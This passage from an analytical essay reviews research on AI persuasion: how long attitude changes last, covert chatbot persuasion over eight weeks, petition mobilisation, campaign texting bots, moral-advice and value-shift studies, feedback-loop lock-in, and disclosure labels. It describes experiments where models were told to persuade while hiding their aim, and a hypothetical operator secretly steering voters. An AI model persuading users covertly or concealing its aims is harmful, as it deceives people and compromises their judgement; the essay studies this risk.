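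Nobody has established why changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories lasted so much better than changes in political attitudes. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had thought seriously about the evidence, which psychologists associate with lasting change. If so, AI's effects in the contests should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because AI's long and rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues instead found that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did, although the human share is too uncertain to tell whether the two differed. Alternatively, political attitudes may drift back because people keep hearing both sides of arguments about taxes or immigration, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may not hear a new argument for it for years.

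### What repeated conversations could do

All of these follow-ups measured how much of the effect remained after people had stopped talking to the persuader. A campaign or a company could instead have the AI return to the subject every month. A simple calculation shows what might happen if effects add up and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, though nobody has tested either assumption.

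After the first conversation the effect is 1, in units of one conversation's effect. A month later 0.4 is left, and the second conversation raises it to 1.4. By the third it is 1.56. The increases get smaller each time, and the total just after a conversation approaches

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

Just before the next conversation, the effect has fallen to 40% of its peak, or 0.67 of a single conversation's effect. With the 12.9 points from the contests, a person's attitude would swing between about 9 and 22 points above where it would otherwise have been. Repetition would make the peak two-thirds higher and, more importantly, keep the effect from ever dropping below two-thirds of a full conversation's worth.

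More frequent conversations would have a much larger combined effect. If the effect faded at the same rate week by week, about 81% of it would remain at the next weekly conversation, and the total would approach 5.2 times the effect of one conversation, or 68 points. Someone who starts near the middle of a 100-point scale can't move that far, so effects can't keep adding up at that rate. A second conversation may have less effect because it repeats arguments the person has already heard, and in the quiz experiment people trusted Claude less as it kept giving them bad advice. But repetition could also have more effect than calculated if a reminder slows forgetting or each conversation brings new arguments.

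If 14% of each conversation's effect never faded, the total effect would have no ceiling, because every conversation would add a little that stayed. Twelve monthly conversations would leave a permanent effect 1.7 times as large as one conversation's immediate effect. In the long run, the size of the permanent part therefore matters more than how fast the rest fades, and researchers know much less about it.

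No study appears to have directly tested any of this with overt persuasion, in which an AI repeatedly argues for the same position. Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

### What fading means for the timing of a commitment

The argument for fixing values early is that people cannot repair their own judgement once it has been compromised. In the contests, people returned most of the way to their earlier attitudes without a second conversation. If AI's influence on values fades in the same way, people who had been misled could recover by waiting, so there would be less reason to fix values beforehand. But none of the follow-ups shows that values behave this way, and in the experiments on conspiracy theories, some changes of belief lasted for months.

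An effect can also fade because people forget the accurate facts that changed their minds, which returns them to a less informed opinion. Researchers can't tell from follow-up surveys whether this has happened or whether people have stopped believing a misleading argument.

The fading of AI influence doesn't help if people make an irreversible choice before it fades. In the donation case, the AI had no detectable effect months later on what people chose to give, but the money they had first given was already gone. Similarly, voters may return to their old views within months of an election, while the winner stays in office for years. A permanent commitment to particular values would be the extreme case. Fading makes an early commitment less necessary, and it also makes a hurried one more dangerous, because the commitment would preserve influence that would otherwise have faded. If people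 voted on one right after conversations like those in the contests, the decision would include 12.9 points of AI influence, compared with about 2 points if they waited ten months without further persuasion.

A defender of early commitment can answer that people won't go ten months without another attempt to persuade them. Someone who consults an AI assistant every day may never go long without one, in which case rapid fading offers little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI. Even then, much depends on whether exposure can stop. Under the first set of assumptions, the influence on a person who ended a long series of monthly conversations would fall from about 22 points to less than 2 within three months. But if 14% of each effect were permanent, a year of such conversations would leave about 22 points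 of permanent influence.

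## Long exposure, political action and persuasion outside the laboratory

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to spend several minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side. In daily life, people mostly choose the subject themselves, so anyone who wanted to use a general-purpose chatbot to persuade them would have to fit the arguments into conversations about other things. Kalla (2026) tested how effective this is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

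### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In this preregistered field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot, so that Kalla could measure how attitudes would have changed anyway. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

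Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-choice question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

An effect of 0.034 SD is too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish reliably from zero. If the groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and the typical chance difference between two such groups, in SDs, is

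√(1/1,050 + 1/1,050) ≈ 0.04

Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would make the estimate somewhat more precise. The covert effect could easily be zero, but the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect even half as large as that of the open conversation.

Exposure was limited mainly because the chatbot could make its arguments only when the topic came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. If covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who received them, the average effect would imply that they reached about 9% of the group (0.034 ÷ 0.36). They could also have reached everyone and worked about a tenth as well. Both explanations are consistent with the averages.

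Even when the topic came up, the chatbot had disadvantages. An argument has to be fairly short to go unnoticed in a conversation about something else, and earlier experiments linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. The effect of anything the chatbot argued in the first week also had seven weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. One reply is that rare exposure is evidence of limited reach, not limited capability. The third group supports this, since a single conversation with a chatbot had a large effect on people once it had their attention. Kalla's conclusion matters more for an election next year, because an argument that hardly anyone hears will change few votes.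 The reply matters more for deciding whether to fix humanity's values within the next few decades, because reach could grow without any improvement in the models, for instance if people began to discuss politics with chatbots every day or if developers let chatbots raise subjects themselves.

Questions about values may also come up more often than questions about economic policy. When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a parent, or about whether to take a better-paid job far from their friends, the chatbot has an opportunity to influence what they care about. The eight-week experiment does not show how much a chatbot could influence someone's values over many such conversations.

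Covert persuasion is nevertheless the clearest case of compromised judgement, because most people would object if they learned that a chatbot had secretly been trying to persuade them for two months. It had very little effect, which counts against the claim that ordinary chatbot use is already compromising people's judgement on a large scale.

### Influence without open argument

Covert influence can work faster when researchers choose the topic. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which participants talked with either a neutral chatbot or one with a liberal or conservative bias, without being told that it might be biased. The researchers created the bias by adding instructions to each of the participant's messages, such as to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat. One task used obscure topics on which few people have strong views, such as the Lacey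 Act of 1900, and a few exchanges were enough to shift opinions.

Everyone in that experiment had to discuss the chosen topic, and most had little prior opinion to defend. Kalla's participants could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy, and the chatbot always argued against a view they already held. Both differences would make the effect smaller in Kalla's study, so the results do not conflict. Writing assistants with a built-in bias do not argue openly, but UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that they shifted users' attitudes even when researchers warned them about the bias.

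A chatbot may also influence its users when nobody has told it to take a side, because its ordinary answers lean one way. All three groups in the eight-week experiment used a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether the unmodified version also moved people's views. To measure that, researchers would need a group that didn't use a chatbot.

### Getting people to act

The donation contest with canvassers showed that AI can affect what people do with a small sum of money. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of actions in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Leading models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, such as one to make seats in parliament match how people vote and another to end the suffering of mother pigs. Researchers told the models not to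 reveal that they were trying to persuade, and conversations lasted about seven minutes. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows how much each behaviour increased compared with the control group.

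| Behaviour | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Directing charity money to the organisation rather than elsewhere | 11.3 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Share of a cash bonus donated | 4.9 pp (8 pence) | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | 2.3 | Not measured |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically clear when a single petition, about child poverty, was excluded. The rise in signatures between the experiments is not good evidence that AI was becoming more persuasive, because the second experiment used a different mix of models and petitions and tested instructions designed to get people to act.

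Some of the effect may not come from persuasion in the usual sense. The control conversations had nothing to do with the petitions, so participants who discussed their petition had seven more minutes to think about it before deciding whether to sign. Even a neutral discussion might have produced some extra signatures.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasive strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. With so few data points, both estimates are imprecise. By the usual formula, the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the second with one between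 about −0.6 and 0.8. The link may be weak, but these figures alone don't show that it is absent.

In the first experiment, telling a model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, this strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. A model that could choose among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

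So the finding from *Levers* and the contests that facts persuade seems to apply to opinions more than to actions. The reason seems to be that much of the effect on signing was what political scientists call mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think, rather than persuasion, which changes their minds. Further analysis found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

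Mobilisation is less of a threat to people's values, because it works with the values they already have. It may still compromise their judgement about what to do. Someone might object on learning that a chatbot had been told to hide its aim while leading them towards a pledge in small steps. Mobilisation also matters for value commitments, since a campaign to write certain values into a constitution would need signatures and votes. AI could help such a campaign win by getting sympathisers to act, without making the public any more convinced that the values were right.

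Signing a petition takes only a minute, however, and the participants earned about £12 an hour for talking with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to harder choices, such as whether to get vaccinated. Because all eight strategies produced sizable effects, the researchers suspect that the main obstacle to using AI this way is getting people to talk with it at all.

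### Campaigns and influence operations

Political campaigns have met this obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text with voters. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot.

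These figures measure use and don't show whether anyone changed their mind. They also come from a firm and a campaign that both have reasons to present the technology favourably. As a rough guide, about one in 25 participants in the US election experiment switched the candidate they said they would vote for. If the same share of Parsi's 400 voters had switched, he would have gained 16 votes. At that rate, all of Vector's conversations together would have changed 1,400 votes across many contests, even if the effect didn't fade.

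The estimate could be too high or too low. People who answer a campaign's text may already like the candidate, so the chatbot has fewer minds to change but more supporters to mobilise. But Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, much longer than in any of the experiments. Vector trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, which did worse than basic instructions in *Levers*. Santalucia recalls a woman who, after more than half an hour, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone. Her story suggests that some voters would tell a campaign's chatbot things that no questionnaire collects, though it doesn't show that she changed her mind about anything.

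Foreign influence operations have also had trouble finding an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts active before the midterms drew attention mostly from within their own circles. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts.

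All three operations relied on posts and articles, not on long conversations with individuals, where AI has done best in experiments. Their limited reach is therefore weak evidence about what conversational persuasion could do. The same is true of AI-generated advertising. Spending on it rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads made little difference. They may be right, but the defeats don't prove it, because a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the ads.

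Surveys of earlier elections have the same gap. Hindustan Times' *Could AI tilt the outcome of elections?* reports that a panel of academics found AI in use in four out of five elections in 2024 and judged more than two-thirds of the recorded uses harmful, but that nobody has established whether any of it mattered. AI Snake Oil's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives a milder picture of the same year, finding no intent to deceive in half of the cases it reviewed. It argues that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of distributing it, which was always the harder part.

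On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them, which avoids the problem of reach. Researchers ran a field experiment there with undisclosed AI accounts, but it ended early. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the accounts' tactics. It documents how AI argues with people who don't know that it is AI, but it does not give a clean estimate of how many minds the accounts changed.

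### The dispute over real-world effects

Some writers doubt the danger because persuasion has large effects in experiments but small visible effects outside them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. He thinks this also bears on AI progress in general. Models have improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows how well this progress carries over to "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to measure. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare fuzzy task for which researchers can compare test results with events in the world, and he thinks the comparison counts against the tests.

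Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, accepts that AI is persuasive but calls this the "easy" part. He writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he also argues that political views are hard to shift, people are generally sceptical of political messages, and any new message has to compete with many others.

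Simon cites a separate paper on political campaigns, in which Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This saving is useful but modest for a technology that makes arguments almost free, because the estimates include the cost of getting voters' attention, which AI does little to lower.

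People who take the danger more seriously reply that a small advantage is enough at a large scale. According to Vanguard, Rand told AFP that effects as large as those in the election experiments could sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the attention that a campaign must pay for. Suppose that 40 million voters used a chatbot whose operator had secretly set it to argue against one policy. If it moved them by the 1 percentage point that Kalla measured, 400,000 people would change sides. That could decide a close referendum, and few users would have reason to suspect it.

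The reply also has weak points. Covert persuasion may have no effect, even if it reaches 40 million people. The operator's employees might expose the scheme, or a rival company's chatbot might push its users the other way. But the scenario is realistic enough that the low reach of campaigns and foreign governments should not reassure anyone about the companies that run the chatbots.

A small effect on many people also matters more for elections than for the argument about fixing values. Elections have thresholds, so a one-point shift can change who governs. The argument for fixing values early requires that people's later judgement become so unreliable that today's would be a better guide. A one-point shift on one policy is far from that, even if it reaches everyone. Persuasion would come closer if a few companies moved people in the same direction on hundreds of questions over many years,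 and an eight-week experiment on a single policy can't rule that out.

### What the lack of evidence can show

How much Tadepalli's missing evidence proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed an effect if there had been one. In a randomised experiment on a question with two answers, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

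where p is the share of people who would give one of the answers anyway and d is the size of the effect. With opinion evenly divided, p is 0.5. An effect of 21 percentage points then requires about 90 people per group. An effect of 1 point requires 40,000, far more than Kalla's whole experiment. Without random assignment it is harder still, because an election result reflects the economy, the candidates and everything else at once.

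The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against very large ones. If AI had moved millions of voters by 20 points, the results would probably have looked strange, but the midterms went much as many polls had predicted. This is almost no evidence against effects of a point or two, which are the ones the argument from scale is about.

The record is less informative because researchers know only about the influence operations that someone caught, and successful ones may be better hidden. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, notes that people who have been targeted have an incentive not to publicise it. Private messaging apps are hard to monitor, and researchers depend on social media companies for much of their data. Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit accounts, warns in the same article that the greater harm may be a gradual loss of trust in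 institutions, which election results can't measure.

Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Katie Harbath, a consultant on technology and politics, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with chatbots. If so, the midterms showed what beginners could do with the technology. Tadepalli's argument still has some force in that case. A tool that could talk almost anyone into anything would show results without much practice, and campaigns that spent $187 million on AI-generated ads would have had good reason to buy it.

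Kalla's experiment is better evidence than this general silence because it tested for an effect directly, with a control group, but it covered only one policy and one way of delivering the arguments. A more direct test of whether long exposure can change what people value would have people regularly ask the chatbot for advice on personal decisions, or let the chatbot raise subjects itself.

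## Whether AI changes moral judgements and values

Most of the experiments so far measured attitudes to policies or beliefs about facts, but a few came closer to measuring values. In some, AI gave advice about what a person ought to do, and at least one measured people's general values before and after a conversation with a chatbot.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) chose dilemmas that people might take to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. British participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

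In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice for each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. This effect did not clearly depend on the supposed source, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

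The second study tested whether a bad record would make an AI less persuasive. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked an "AdviceAI" some questions of their own, then read its advice on the dilemma and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had set AdviceAI to give useless replies to their questions. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants trusted this version much less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as the other version's did.

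Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, and altruistic advice moved them 6 to 11 points the other way. Both effects are probably larger than they would be for a typical dilemma, because the researchers used only two of the six dilemmas, chosen from those in which advice had clearly worked in the first study.

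People did resist when the reasons were absurd. In the third study, 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also read plausible reasons for it, another read only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third was told that laptops can become sentient and that aliens might reward a shrewd seller. The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not clearly add to this. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

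Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong. In the policy experiments, by contrast, AI became more persuasive when it supplied more facts. Deference is more worrying, because participants largely rejected the idea that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. If it moved them anyway, their judgement was compromised. The evidence for deference isn't conclusive, because no group answered twice without advice, and some people may have changed their answer just by thinking about the dilemma again.

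Distrust of AI doesn't seem to stop it from influencing moral judgements in other countries either. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Unlike Landes and colleagues, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed their participants again later, though their group was much smaller. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, they asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The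 persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues say that the effect became stronger over time. But the control ratings had also fallen by then, from 5.58 to 5.38. Subtracting the change in the control ratings gives the same effect both times:

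(7.479 − 6.977) − (5.580 − 5.548) ≈ 0.47 right after the conversation

(7.479 − 6.805) − (5.580 − 5.378) ≈ 0.47 two weeks later

The effect, equivalent to about 6 points on a 0–100 scale, neither grew nor faded, whereas effects on political attitudes had shrunk by more than half within a month. The push towards strictness had a larger effect, equivalent to about 16 points right after the conversation, but that estimate is based on only 26 people.

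Part of these effects may come from the study's design. As with belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, an unusually high or low first rating tends to move back towards the average without any persuasion, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Stable control ratings don't rule this out, because their average was close to the middle of the scale, so upward and downward drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation.

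Despite the paper's title, the participants rated particular acts rather than reporting their general values. If they had come to care less about fairness, for example, they should also have wanted milder punishment for people who acted unfairly. The effect on punishment was small and inconsistent, and the chatbot's arguments for leniency did not clearly change it. This suggests that the chatbot changed little beyond people's opinion of the act it discussed.

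### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people while they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

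A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 extended this to more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the study tested about 2,500 people, and biased suggestions moved them roughly half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12.5 points out of 100, close to the effect of a whole conversation in the contests with human experts. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who co-wrote the study, says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people now encounter AI suggestions in email, documents and social media.

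Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own view. Information scientist Mor Naaman calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Rahman, Sadek and Desai note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) that the suggestions also had more influence when an assistant offered them as people wrote than when they were shown as static text.

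Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so the effect may not come only from people believing what they have written. Reading a suggestion while forming an opinion may be enough to change it.

Most people would probably object if they learned that their writing software had been set to favour one side, so this is a fairly clear case of compromised judgement. It is less clear whether their values change too. Someone can turn against the death penalty because they now put more weight on mercy, or because they now think courts convict too many innocent people. An attitude question records the same change in both cases.

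### A direct measurement of values

Rahman and colleagues measured values with a questionnaire based on the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite each other. One part of the circle concerns a person's own interests, such as independence, pleasure, achievement and power, and the rest concerns relations with other people, such as tradition, security and care for others. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person.

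Two hundred American adults each wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma they completed a different third of the questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

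The main score was the importance of personal values minus that of social ones. People who talked with a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) compared with those who only read a text. A shift of that size would move an average person past a seventh to a fifth of the other participants. Most of it came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while concern for others barely fell. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which people handled without AI in about six minutes.

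Because the change disappeared within minutes, the conversation more likely affected which of their values people had in mind than altered their lasting standards. Rahman and colleagues compare this to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. Even a brief effect could matter to someone who accepts the job before it wears off.

The cause is uncertain. Conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the fixed text and could introduce considerations that the text lacked. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualistic outlook of the Western societies that supplied much of their training material, but the experiment did not test this.

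All three companies' models moved people in the same direction, so competing chatbots may not cancel out one another's influence. However, all three models had the same instructions, and every conversation began with the same question, which may explain some of the similarity.

### How much adults' values change anyway

Whether half a standard deviation is a large shift depends on how much adults' values change without AI. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ranking of their values generally changed slowly, over years, through sustained experience. Short interventions can still affect how people answer. A review of 25 experiments designed to shift values found small to medium effects, and one 30-minute exercise in caring about others still had an effect four weeks later. The AI conversations produced an immediate shift of similar size, although nobody had told the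 models to change people's values.

In panel studies, researchers question the same people repeatedly over years. Some people's answers fluctuate around a settled view, while others change and stay changed. Researchers need at least three surveys to tell the two patterns apart, because fluctuating answers tend to return towards where they started. By this test, the shift in values looks like a fluctuation and the shift in judgements of immoral acts looks more lasting, though two weeks is short compared with the years of a panel study.

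In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the control ratings fell by 0.2 points over two weeks without any persuasion, which is more than two-fifths of the chatbot's effect in the leniency condition. A year-long experiment would need a comparison group even more, because jobs, children and the news would also change people's values in that time.

### The feedback loop between models and users

AI could also change values without arguing for any particular one. Models are trained on what people write, people adopt some of the views they read in model outputs, and later models are trained on what those people write. Over many rounds, a society's opinions could become less varied without anyone intending it.

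*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides evidence for one link in this loop. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with a biased AI made them more biased. But the task tested perception, and people may give up a view about faces more easily than a moral one.

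*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the whole loop mathematically. Each person gathers evidence about an unknown quantity, tells an AI what they believe, and receives a summary of what everyone believes. The summary already includes the person's own earlier opinion, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

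Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group becomes locked in to a false belief if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which repeated opinions gain strength in each round of the loop. If it is 1.1, they are almost 14,000 times as strong after 100 rounds, while each new piece of evidence counts for no more than the first did. The group becomes certain of whatever its early errors suggested. If the factor is 0.9, the effect of repetition fades and the evidence prevails. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, although Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as a group grows.

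The people in this model never talk to one another, and they estimate a quantity that has a correct answer. If moral anti-realism is true, no set of values is correct. The group would still converge, but on an arbitrary set of values instead of a false belief.

In simulations, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of a small OpenAI model differing opinions on a question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's views. On all four questions tested, the copies' opinions converged near one extreme, which shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and real people have friends, experiences and interests that lead them towards other views.

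The data on real users are much less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed almost 840,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, measuring how varied the ideas in users' messages were, with a focus on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

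Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure also has a basic weakness as evidence about values, because it tracks what people type into a chatbot. Someone who starts using the chatbot mainly for homework will write about fewer moral subjects even if their moral views have not changed.

The experiment on values tests narrowing more directly, though over less than an hour. Participants who talked with a model moved in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that they came to rank their values more alike. By the third dilemma, they did differ less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. A common influence therefore does not immediately make people's values the same. If it eventually did, fixing values early would be a strange remedy, since committing to them would also stop people from developing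 different ones.

### From attitudes to values

These results are some evidence that values are harder to change than attitudes. The shift in judgements about immoral acts hardly extended to punishment, and the shift in general values was gone by the next task. If this pattern holds, the danger to values is smaller than the large effects on policy attitudes suggest.

The opposite error is also possible, because a person's values could change while their policy attitudes stay the same. Someone might keep all their political opinions but gradually come to put their career ahead of their friends. Lang (2025) observes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that values sometimes shift so gradually that a person notices only when an event or conflict draws attention to the change. Lang sees this as a dilemma for designers of personal AI advisers. An adviser that keeps adjusting to its user's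 latest values may go along with a change the user would regret, while one that holds to the user's original values may obstruct real growth.

A rough calculation shows how much a short experiment could miss. Suppose that a tenth of the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, about 0.04 points, never faded. The standard deviation of their main score was 0.84 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 in a simple comparison, researchers would need about

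16 × 0.84² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 7,000 people per group

The experiment had 50. But if a person had 25 such conversations and the remaining effects added up, their values would move by a full point, more than one standard deviation, even though no single conversation would have a detectable lasting effect.

The lasting effects of these conversations would add up this way only if they all went in the same direction. If each conversation pushed people at random towards personal or social values, most of the pushes would cancel out. The typical total after 25 conversations would be about 0.2 points, and the average across many people would be close to zero. The agreement among the three companies' models therefore matters more than the size of the shift. It is also possible that none of the shift lasts after a conversation ends.

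A longer experiment could distinguish these possibilities far more easily than a larger one. If small remaining effects added up to a full point, a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect the change, by the same formula. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for personal advice for several months or to go without one. They could then measure values well after the last conversation, to avoid counting values that were only briefly in mind as lasting change.

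## Protection against AI persuasion

More persuasive AI would compromise people's judgement only if their defences did not improve as quickly. Since 2025, researchers have tested several defences, from a one-line label to a second AI that monitors the conversation.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest measure is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as the work of an expert AI or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way. *Persuasion with Large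 Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But people can rate an argument lower and still be persuaded by it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot about policies on which *Levers* had found fairly large effects. Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone in both groups knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and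 that it should hide its aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

This comes close to testing whether the chatbot compromised people's judgement. The chatbot had about half as much effect on people who knew its instructions, so the other half seems to have depended on people not knowing them. However, those who knew the instructions had read them before the conversation, which may have put them on guard against good arguments as well as bad ones.

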